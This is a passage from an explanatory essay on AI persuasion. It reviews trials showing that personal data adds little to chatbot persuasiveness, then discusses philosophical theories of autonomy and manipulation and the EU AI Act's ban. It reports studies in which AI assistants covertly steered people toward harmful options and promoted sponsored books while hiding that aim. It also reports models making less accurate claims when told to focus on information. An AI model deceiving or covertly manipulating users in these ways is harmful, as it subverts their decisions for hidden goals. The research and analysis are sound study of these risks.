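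An increase from 34 to 44 would be large, but with only 150 debates in each group the estimate is very imprecise. The effect of the six facts on the odds could plausibly be anything from a 2.9 percent fall to a 127.6 percent rise. The original article reported the effect as statistically significant because of a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, give the corrected p-value as 0.07 and say the comparison can't establish that personalisation helped. Human debaters who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't.

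The largest trial is far more precise. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and her explanation of it. They trained others on conversations that included this information and facts such as age, education and party. They trained a separate model to pick, from a dozen or more possible replies, the one most likely to persuade that participant. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point. A typical conversation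 moved people by 9.4 points, so personal data contributed about a twentieth of the effect.

| Change to the persuader | Extra movement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Giving it personal data | 0.43 |
| Training it with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking the reply predicted to persuade most (openly available models) | 2.32 |
| Letting GPT-4o converse instead of writing one message | 2.94 |
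| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

Models also persuaded people more when they made more factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more opinion change, so personal data added roughly as much persuasion as one and a half extra claims. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. The inaccuracy itself didn't seem to help, because telling a model to invent facts made it no more persuasive.

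The order in the table may not hold for every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that the same instruction to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models less so.

### Why the results differ

Studies disagree about personalisation mostly because they make different comparisons. Personalisation looks powerful when researchers compare a matched advertisement with a mismatched one, or a machine that has personal data with a human who doesn't. When they compare the same machine with and without the data, the benefit is usually small or too uncertain to detect. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes an example from a series of experiments by Lin and others. Three experiments used only personalised chatbots, and an analysis of the conversations ranked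 personalisation as the most effective strategy. A fourth added chatbots that didn't personalise, and found no significant difference.

Even an "unpersonalised" chatbot learns about a person while talking to her. If she says she opposes a new railway because it would cut through her farm, the chatbot has learned something more useful than her age or education, and it can respond to that objection. Some of the 2.94 points that GPT-4o gained from conversing may come from what it learns this way, although a conversation also takes longer and leaves room for more claims. The trials therefore measure what a file on someone adds to a chatbot that can already learn about her by talking to her, and they don't show that personal information is useless for persuasion.

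The files also contained fairly little information. Yazan and colleagues cite an argument that demographic facts shouldn't help persuade a person unless she cares about them, and that deeper traits such as moral values might work better. This could explain the 2024 null result, but it fits the *Science* study less well, because the models in that study had each participant's own reasons for her opinion.

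A small average effect can also result from a strong effect on a few people, such as the susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' simulation. A mean gain of 0.43 points could reflect a tiny shift in everyone, or a shift of about 21 points in 2 percent of participants and none in the rest. Researchers would have to look for such a group separately in the trials with real people.

### Newer models and more intimate data

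Yazan and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 407 people with a fictional decision about flood defences. Participants read experts' advice to set aside money for risks, decided whether to approve that budget, and then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. Everyone got the same arguments, but some assistants explained them through the participant's work, studies or hobbies. Some were also warm, with praise and emojis. The neutral assistant that didn't tailor its explanations reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. In every group, most people who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

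This is a clear case of an AI persuading people without knowing them. It is weaker evidence against subtle tailoring, because the assistant told people it would explain things "based on your background in" their field. Such obvious tailoring may put people off. An engineer, for example, may find it patronising to have public spending explained in terms of bridges.

Google DeepMind tested much richer data in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had a profile based on a long survey of their personality, life events, habits and hobbies. Another group's chatbot remembered their earlier conversations, and a control group's had neither. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days went on, but personalisation didn't affect this or make them more likely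 to accept the chatbot's impossible suggestions in a separate task. People whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations may have accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but this finding was exploratory.

After the first conversation, both personalised groups reported being less inclined to take the advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The memory-based chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on yet, so the instruction to personalise may have put people off more than the data did. The gap narrowed later in the week for the group with survey profiles. None of these chatbots was set up to steer people toward a particular outcome, so the experiment tests whether personal data make people more dependent on advice, not whether the data help someone steer people.

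One small study has tested Harari's prediction about sensors. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against one of their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received the measurements. When it did, people's opinions moved an extra 0.57 points toward its position on a seven-point scale. People moved toward its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements, compared with 12 of 46 without them.

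The chatbot may have been more persuasive because of its instructions rather than the measurements. The version that received the measurements was also told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, while the other version wasn't. It asked fewer questions and made more statements, and this more assertive style could have persuaded people. A better control would have given the chatbot the same instructions with someone else's heartbeat data. If that version had persuaded people just as well, their own data would have added nothing. With 24 participants, the size of the effect is also uncertain.

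### Hidden goals and sales

Harari worries most about persuaders that conceal their aims. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical dilemmas and an AI assistant to discuss them with. Some assistants were designed to help, and others to covertly promote a harmful option. In emotional dilemmas, such as how to handle a conflict, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8 percent of cases with the helpful assistant and 42.3 percent with a manipulative one. Giving the manipulative assistant a set of established psychological tactics made little difference, with a figure of 41.5 percent. Most participants considered the manipulative assistants helpful.

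A chatbot with a hidden commercial goal can also influence people's real choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book from a catalogue, a fifth of which the researchers had randomly labelled as sponsored in their own records. When people used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent chose one, about as many as expected by chance. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8 percent, with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but didn't promote them. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote those books, 61.2 percent of people chose one. All five language models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had similar effects.

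The chatbot lost some but not all of its influence when it was instructed to hide the promotion. In that condition, 40.7 percent of people still chose a sponsored book, and few could identify what the chatbot had promoted. Open labels and a warning reduced the original 61.2 percent to 55.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The stakes were low, though, since about two-thirds of participants gave up the book they had chosen when offered a dollar instead. It is much easier to sway someone's choice between two novels she cares little about than her choice between two careers.

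Neither experiment varied how much the assistant knew about each person. The large changes came from giving it a different goal. A shopper presumably tells a bookselling chatbot what she likes to read, and the chatbot may not need to know anything else. Personal data might still help a dishonest seller decide whom to approach. In Sabour's financial dilemmas, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful option. A seller who could identify such people might profit from sending them the same pitch that fails with others.

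### Time, attention and opposition

Most of these trials measured opinions minutes after the message. In the *Science* study, conversations with GPT-4o lasted about nine minutes, and between 36 and 42 percent of their original effect remained when the researchers contacted some participants again a month later. If the benefit of personal data faded at the same rate, its 0.43 points would shrink to less than 0.2. But it may fade more slowly, because a message tied to someone's own life might be easier to remember, or faster, if people notice that the message was tailored to them.

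Experiments also guarantee people's attention, which campaigns have to win. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a real campaign advertisement. But the advertisement took a minute or less, while people in the chatbot group typically exchanged seven turns and received more than 600 words. They were also paid to take part. People generally prefer shopping to politics, as Margetts remarks, and voters at home can close the chat window.

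Personal data may therefore help a campaign more by getting people to listen than by making its message more persuasive. Suppose 5,000 of Harari's 100,000 undecided Pennsylvanians agree to talk to a campaign's chatbot and 5 percent of those change their vote. That yields 250 votes. Making the conversation a twentieth more persuasive, as personal data did in the *Science* study, would add about 12 votes. Using the data to double the number who agree to talk would add another 250, if the additional people were just as persuadable. The political trials gave everyone the message, so they can't measure this advantage.

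An election also has more than one persuader. The flood experiment came closest to including an opponent, since participants heard from experts before the assistant argued against those experts, but the experts couldn't reply. If two equally persuasive chatbots argued opposite sides and their effects added up, they would cancel out. If only one used personal data, the extra half a point could then decide a very close contest, even though it is a small part of what either chatbot achieves. That advantage would disappear if both campaigns bought the same data.

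## Whether a steered choice is still one's own

Most trials found that personal data make messages only a little more persuasive, but someone moved by a tailored message might still ask whether her choice was her own. Harari answers that no choice is ever one's own, at least in the sense he thinks liberals need. In *A Future Without Free Will*, excerpted from *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, he calls free will a myth and says that liberals are wrong to think feelings reflect it. At Davos, he told people to get used to being "hackable animals" instead of "mysterious souls". If liberalism rests on free will and free will doesn't exist, liberalism rests on a myth.

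### Caused choices and free ones

Harari's inference works only if a choice that has causes can't be free. Compatibilists deny this, holding that free will and moral responsibility are compatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. On a typical compatibilist account, a woman accepts a job freely if she accepts it because she wants it, after weighing it up, and would have declined if the pay had been worse. This can be true even if her genes and upbringing explain why she weighed the job as she did. Removing the causes wouldn't obviously make her freer, because a choice that came from a random event in her brain would have less to do with her.

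Many liberals never relied on the idea of an uncaused will. Mill opens *On Liberty* by saying that his subject is not "the so-called Liberty of the Will" but the limits of society's power over the individual, and he believed that human actions have causes like everything else. A review of *Homo Deus* in Prospect (2016) called the liberalism Harari attacks a caricature, which seems fair on this point. Kant comes closer to what Harari describes, since he thought that people who reason about what to do must regard themselves as free from anything external to their will. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), most modern theories of autonomy require that a person be competent to reason and control herself, and that her motives in some sense be her own. A person whose desires have causes can meet both conditions.

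Harari also relies on a kind of freedom that has nothing to do with determinism. The Forward's *Yuval Noah Harari Thinks We Should Challenge Liberal Myths* quotes his complaint that illiberal regimes make free speech more difficult even outside their borders. A writer who stays silent out of fear has lost some of this freedom, whether or not his choices were determined.

A better version of Harari's argument is about outsiders' access to the inner forces that shape a person's choices. Harari says that for all practical purposes it used to be reasonable to claim free will, because outsiders couldn't see those forces. Hacking would end that protection. This version needs no theory about whether desires have causes, but it depends on a distinction between a desire with ordinary causes and one that somebody else arranged.

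### Professor Plum

The philosopher Derk Pereboom has an argument that threatens to erase that difference. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, describe its four cases, all set in a deterministic world:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Professor Plum reasons about his situation. This makes his reasoning strongly selfish, and he decides to kill White.
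2. Manipulators program Plum in advance, so that he later reasons in the same selfish way and makes the same decision.
3. Plum grows up in a selfish society that gives him the same tendencies.
4. Plum acquires the same tendencies in the ordinary way, and nobody manipulates him.

Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions in every case. For example, he responds to reasons, and his decision fits his attitudes to his own desires. Yet most people feel that he isn't responsible in the first case. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either. He thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors beyond his control determined all four decisions. If so, nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything.

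Some compatibilists reply that there is a relevant difference somewhere in the series. For example, the button might bypass capacities that an upbringing develops. Philosophers call this a soft-line reply. Its weakness is that Pereboom can usually redesign the case so that Plum meets whatever condition they add. Demetriou, in *The Soft-line Solution*, argues that the first case is persuasive because it is ambiguous about how the button causes the decision, and that compatibilists can answer it once the ambiguity is resolved.

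Michael McKenna takes a hard line and refuses to accept that the manipulated Plum isn't responsible. He starts from the fourth case, where Plum is an ordinary person. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, so she should remain undecided. If the cases don't differ, she should be undecided about the first one too. *Resisting the manipulation argument* (McKenna 2014) develops this reply. Moore argues that the leading hard-line replies fail, including those that rely on how a decision looks from the agent's own point of view.

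Other cases suggest that manipulation, rather than determinism, undermines responsibility. In a variation on a case by Alfred Mele, manipulators give a kind woman a killer's values, but until the last moment chance could lead her to kill one neighbour, kill his twin or faint. Her choice isn't determined, yet she still doesn't seem responsible for it. Stephen Kearns poses a dilemma for the manipulation argument. If the manipulation removes responsibility, the argument doesn't extend to ordinary people, who haven't been manipulated in this way. If it doesn't, the argument should work just as well without manipulators, and Kearns describes cases in which it fails without them.

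Pereboom's argument remains a serious challenge to moral responsibility, but it does little to support Harari's thesis. Someone who doesn't deserve blame for her choices may still have a right to make them. John Martin Fischer suggests that people's reactions to Plum are about his autonomy rather than his responsibility, and Fischer thinks responsibility doesn't require autonomy. If the four cases were alike in every way that matters, the button would leave Plum no less free than an ordinary upbringing would, and Harari could hardly warn that hacking is a new threat to human freedom. To support that warning, he needs a theory on which a steered choice is less a person's own than a choice with ordinary causes.

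### Ana's loan

Suppose a company finds that Ana borrows when she is lonely at night, and its feed starts showing her loan offers then. The offers state the interest and fees correctly. The company has tested the timing on two random groups of 1,000 people like her. In one group, 60 people accepted an offer that came on a lonely night, while 20 in the other accepted the same offer at midday. At one o'clock one morning, Ana borrows €2,000 for a holiday.

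Harry Frankfurt would ask whether Ana wants to be moved by her desire to borrow. He meant this as an account of free will, but philosophers have adopted it as a model of autonomy. If Ana taps "accept" while wishing that she didn't borrow to cheer herself up, she resembles an addict who hates his addiction, and the feed has helped her act on a desire she rejects. If she approves of the desire at the time, Frankfurt's account implies no loss of autonomy, even if she is appalled the next morning.

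Frankfurt's view faces a harder case when the feed has shaped her approval too. Suppose it has spent a year showing her cheerful posts by people who borrow to travel, and she now approves wholeheartedly. Frankfurt accepts that this makes no difference, because he thinks the origin of a person's motives doesn't affect how freely she acts on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he later described endorsement as satisfaction with a motive, meaning an absence of "restlessness or resistance". But a system that earns money from accepted loans has an incentive to remove her resistance, so her choice is most likely to pass Frankfurt's test when the steering has worked best. Asking whether she approves of her approval doesn't help, since the feed could have shaped that as well.

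Gerald Dworkin tried to solve this by requiring procedural independence, meaning that nothing has subverted the reflection behind Ana's approval. Hypnosis and deception clearly subvert it. The cheerful posts are harder to classify, because a friend who spent a year praising travel might have changed her mind just as much. The timing is harder still, because the feed targeted moments when she was tired and lonely but didn't make her so.

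Dworkin later dropped the requirement that people identify with their desires. According to a note to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he instead required, among other things, the capacity to ask whether they do. Ana still has that capacity. Dworkin also thought of autonomy as a feature of a person more than of a single act, so he could call her autonomous despite one bad night. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether taking the loan was her own choice.

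Another of Mele's stories suggests that the origin of a motive does matter. Overnight, a team of psychologists replaces the values of Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth, with those of a killer named Chuck. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, checks this desire against her new values, finds that it fits and acts on it. Chuck has the same values, but he deliberately made himself ruthless. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for his killing but Sally is not responsible for hers, even though only their histories differ.

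On John Christman's historical account, a person's autonomy depends, roughly, on whether she would accept how her desire developed if she reflected on it properly. Ana would probably be disgusted if she saw the company's test results, so Christman can say she lost some autonomy even if she approved of borrowing at the time. But her answer may depend on how someone describes the process to her. "We show you offers when you find them most useful" sounds better than "We wait until you're lonely." Her desire to borrow may also have an innocent history that goes back years, in which case the feed only triggered it.

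Shaped endorsement also remains a problem. Someone who has used the feed since she was nine might not mind the test results. Christman would discount her acceptance if something had distorted her reflection, but he has to say how much distortion is too much. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, mentions conditions that effectively prevent reflection and says it is unclear whether typical victims of oppression face them. A feed that only made late-night lending seem normal would fall far short of preventing reflection. Unlike Sally, she also has no earlier adult values that the feed replaced.

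Raz's theory doesn't depend on what Ana would accept. He requires independence from another person's will, and *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) quotes his view that manipulation leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Ana can still decline the loan, but the company has arranged for her worst hour to serve its own purpose, even if the test results wouldn't bother her.

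If a software bug caused loan offers to appear only after midnight, Ana would borrow as often and owe as much, but nobody would be using her. Raz's condition explains why the deliberate version wrongs her, but it doesn't cover the harm that both versions do to her judgment. It can also be unclear whose will Ana is subject to, since an algorithm may have found the pattern without any employee knowing about her. But the company chose the goal, ran the test and kept the timing that sold more loans, so she is probably subject to the company's will.

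On relational accounts, Ana's autonomy depends on her circumstances as well as her mind. Some require that other people don't hold too much power over her choices, and others that she has enough self-worth to trust her own judgment. Joel Anderson adds that people need social "scaffolding", including technology, to live autonomously. Niker's reply to Harari started from a similar view. It matters whether Ana has a friend to call, a cheaper source of credit and a way to switch the offers off. Checking for these can reveal a loss of autonomy even if the feed has shaped everything she thinks about borrowing.

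But these theories might also imply that Ana lacked autonomy before she saw the feed. Critics add that such theories deny autonomy to people who freely choose to live under someone else's authority, as some nuns and soldiers do. And if Ana's "yes" doesn't count because of her circumstances, other people may feel entitled to decide for her. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to reduce that danger in the case of chatbots. It treats vulnerability as a feature of a situation, which includes the user's condition, the topic, the developing relationship and the product's incentives. The assessment expires when the situation ends. Ana would then get protection from loan offers on lonely nights without anyone labelling her a vulnerable person.

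Christman and Raz together come closest to explaining what is wrong with the loan. Christman explains why Ana could disown it, and Raz explains what the company did to her. Neither gives anyone a reason to take over her finances. The encyclopedia's entry on autonomy separates basic autonomy, the minimal status of an independent person who can speak for herself, from an ideal of full authenticity that few people, if any, reach. One steered loan takes Ana further from the ideal but leaves intact her basic autonomy, which is what protects her from paternalism. The natural remedy is to stop the company while still deferring to Ana about her own finances.

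### What makes influence manipulative

The company might reply that all advertisers want to influence people. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what defines it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. They argue that online manipulation works by exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions. Ana's case fits this account well, because she can see the offer but not the reason for its timing, and the company is exploiting her loneliness.

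The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are manipulative even though they are obvious to their targets. Similarly, if the offer carried a label saying "You are seeing this because you tend to borrow late at night", its influence would no longer be hidden, but Ana might borrow anyway. In the e-book experiment, labels and a warning made little difference to how many people chose a promoted book.

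Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, introduced the term "hypernudge" in 2017 for a nudge that uses data to keep adapting to each person. A cafeteria nudges its customers by putting fruit at eye level. To hypernudge them, it would rearrange the shelves for each customer and learn from what they took. The concept explains how a feed can find the hour when Ana is easiest to influence without anyone having thought of it, but not when this is wrong, because the same technique could protect her by hiding loan offers after midnight.

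Defenders of nudges often point out that some arrangement of options is unavoidable, since a feed has to show Ana something at one in the morning. The encyclopedia's answer is that this doesn't justify every arrangement. A man on a crowded subway can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a job rival off the train just as the doors close.

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, puts the fault in the manipulator's attitude to reasons. His *Interpersonal Manipulation* criticises the influential view that manipulation is a kind of trickery that tries to give people beliefs, desires or emotions the manipulator thinks are faulty. In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), he argues that a manipulator aims at a result and doesn't care whether his method reveals good reasons to the other person. Ana's lender chose one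 o'clock because it sold more loans then, and didn't take into account whether she could judge a loan well at that hour.

Klenk's account covers both obvious and hidden manipulation, and it fits companies that optimise for sales or engagement without trying to deceive anyone. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) also argues that technology can manipulate people even though it has no intentions. But carelessness about reasons is very common. A candidate wears a suit to an interview because suits work, although one day's clothes are almost no evidence of how he will do the job, and few people would call him manipulative. Ana's case is more serious because the lender also exploits a weakness, hides what it is doing and leaves her in debt.

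### True facts chosen for their effect

Suppose the lender stops timing its offers and has a chatbot give Ana accurate, relevant facts instead. This could still be very persuasive. In the largest trial of political persuasion, models that made more factual claims changed people's opinions more.

Suppose ten equally important facts bear on whether Ana should borrow, five in favour and five against. The chatbot has learned which three of the favourable facts persuade her most, and it mentions only those. She could end up as misled as if it had lied. If she knows the chatbot is selling loans, she can allow for that and look for the missing facts, but she has no reason to if she thinks it is a neutral adviser.

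Choosing facts for their effect isn't always manipulative. A doctor may warn one smoker about his lungs and tell another that she might not see her grandchildren grow up, because those are the reasons each of them cares about. One way to tell the doctor from the lender is by how each would treat an important fact against their recommendation. The doctor would mention it, or at least answer honestly if asked, while the lender's chatbot would leave it out because it selects facts only by whether they sell loans.

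Barristers leave out facts that hurt their side, but everyone in court knows their role and the other side can reply. Presenting accurate, relevant facts is therefore manipulative when the speaker selects them only for their effect and lets the listener believe the selection is balanced. By this standard, a chatbot that openly argues for one side may not be manipulating anyone, even if it changes many minds.

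### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

In 2020 Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that governments regulated gambling and addictive substances heavily but not online manipulation. The European Union has since banned some of it. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits an AI system when all of the following are true:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
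- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They cause someone to make a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the other ban, it applies only when a system materially distorts behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm, but it doesn't require a manipulative technique. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

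The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. They don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the guidelines, a specific economic situation can include being heavily in debt, but loneliness doesn't count because anyone can experience it. Exploiting loneliness may still fall under the ban on manipulative techniques. So unless Ana is also poor or deep in debt, a regulator would probably have to use that ban and prove each of its elements.

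The hidden timing could well count as a manipulative technique, and the company's own test would help to prove that it changed decisions. Of the 60 people who borrowed on a lonely night, about 20 would have borrowed at midday too. The timing therefore accounts for the other 40 or so, roughly two-thirds of the loans, provided it put nobody off borrowing. The test can't show whether Ana was one of those 40, but the Act also covers distorting the behaviour of a group. The regulator might find harm the hardest part to prove. The guidelines recognise financial harm, but a €2,000 loan could ruin one borrower and hardly trouble another.

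The case of the three well-chosen facts is harder to judge. The guidelines allow persuasion that is open about the system's aims, gives accurate and relevant information, and leaves people able to judge it for themselves. A chatbot that says it is selling loans might qualify, but one that poses as a neutral adviser would be much harder to defend, even if everything it said was true.

Applying Article 5 means comparing Ana's decision with the one she would otherwise have made, and then considering the harm. Nobody has to decide whether she endorses her desire to borrow, which avoids much of the difficulty about shaped endorsement. But the test also leaves a lot of manipulation legal. A feed could exploit her loneliness to sell her a slightly worse holiday at the same price, probably without causing her significant harm.

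### Influence from within

Harari overstated the case in a 2018 Guardian essay when he argued that liberals have strong defences against oppressive governments and bigoted religions but are unprepared for attacks on freedom that come from within the individual. Courts have long set aside contracts that people signed under undue influence, even when they signed willingly. EU law also lets consumers withdraw from most credit agreements within 14 days without giving a reason. Ana can therefore cancel the loan she took out at one in the morning, as long as she returns the money with the interest due so far, and nobody has to decide whether borrowing or cancelling was more truly her own choice.

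These defences work best against a particular bad decision and do much less about slow changes in what a person wants. Suppose that over three years the feed turns Ana into someone who likes living on credit. A regulator might find no single decision to blame on the feed, and Ana wouldn't complain or use her 14 days. Harari's charge is strong here, and theories of autonomy that depend on her endorsement don't do much better than the law.

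It might help to make sure that Ana also hears from people and systems the company doesn't control. The EU's Digital Services Act takes a small step in this direction by requiring very large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling. This will help Ana only if she chooses that version, and a feed that has shaped her tastes may have left her with little desire to do so.

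Harari predicts that manipulation will eventually make people's feelings so unreliable that they will have to trust algorithms, as a pilot with vertigo has to trust his instruments. But the pilot can rely on his instruments because his vertigo doesn't affect them. If the company that sends Ana loan offers also runs the assistant she asks about them, the assistant isn't an independent check on her feelings. If she doubts what she feels at one in the morning, she would do better to wait until daylight or call a friend.
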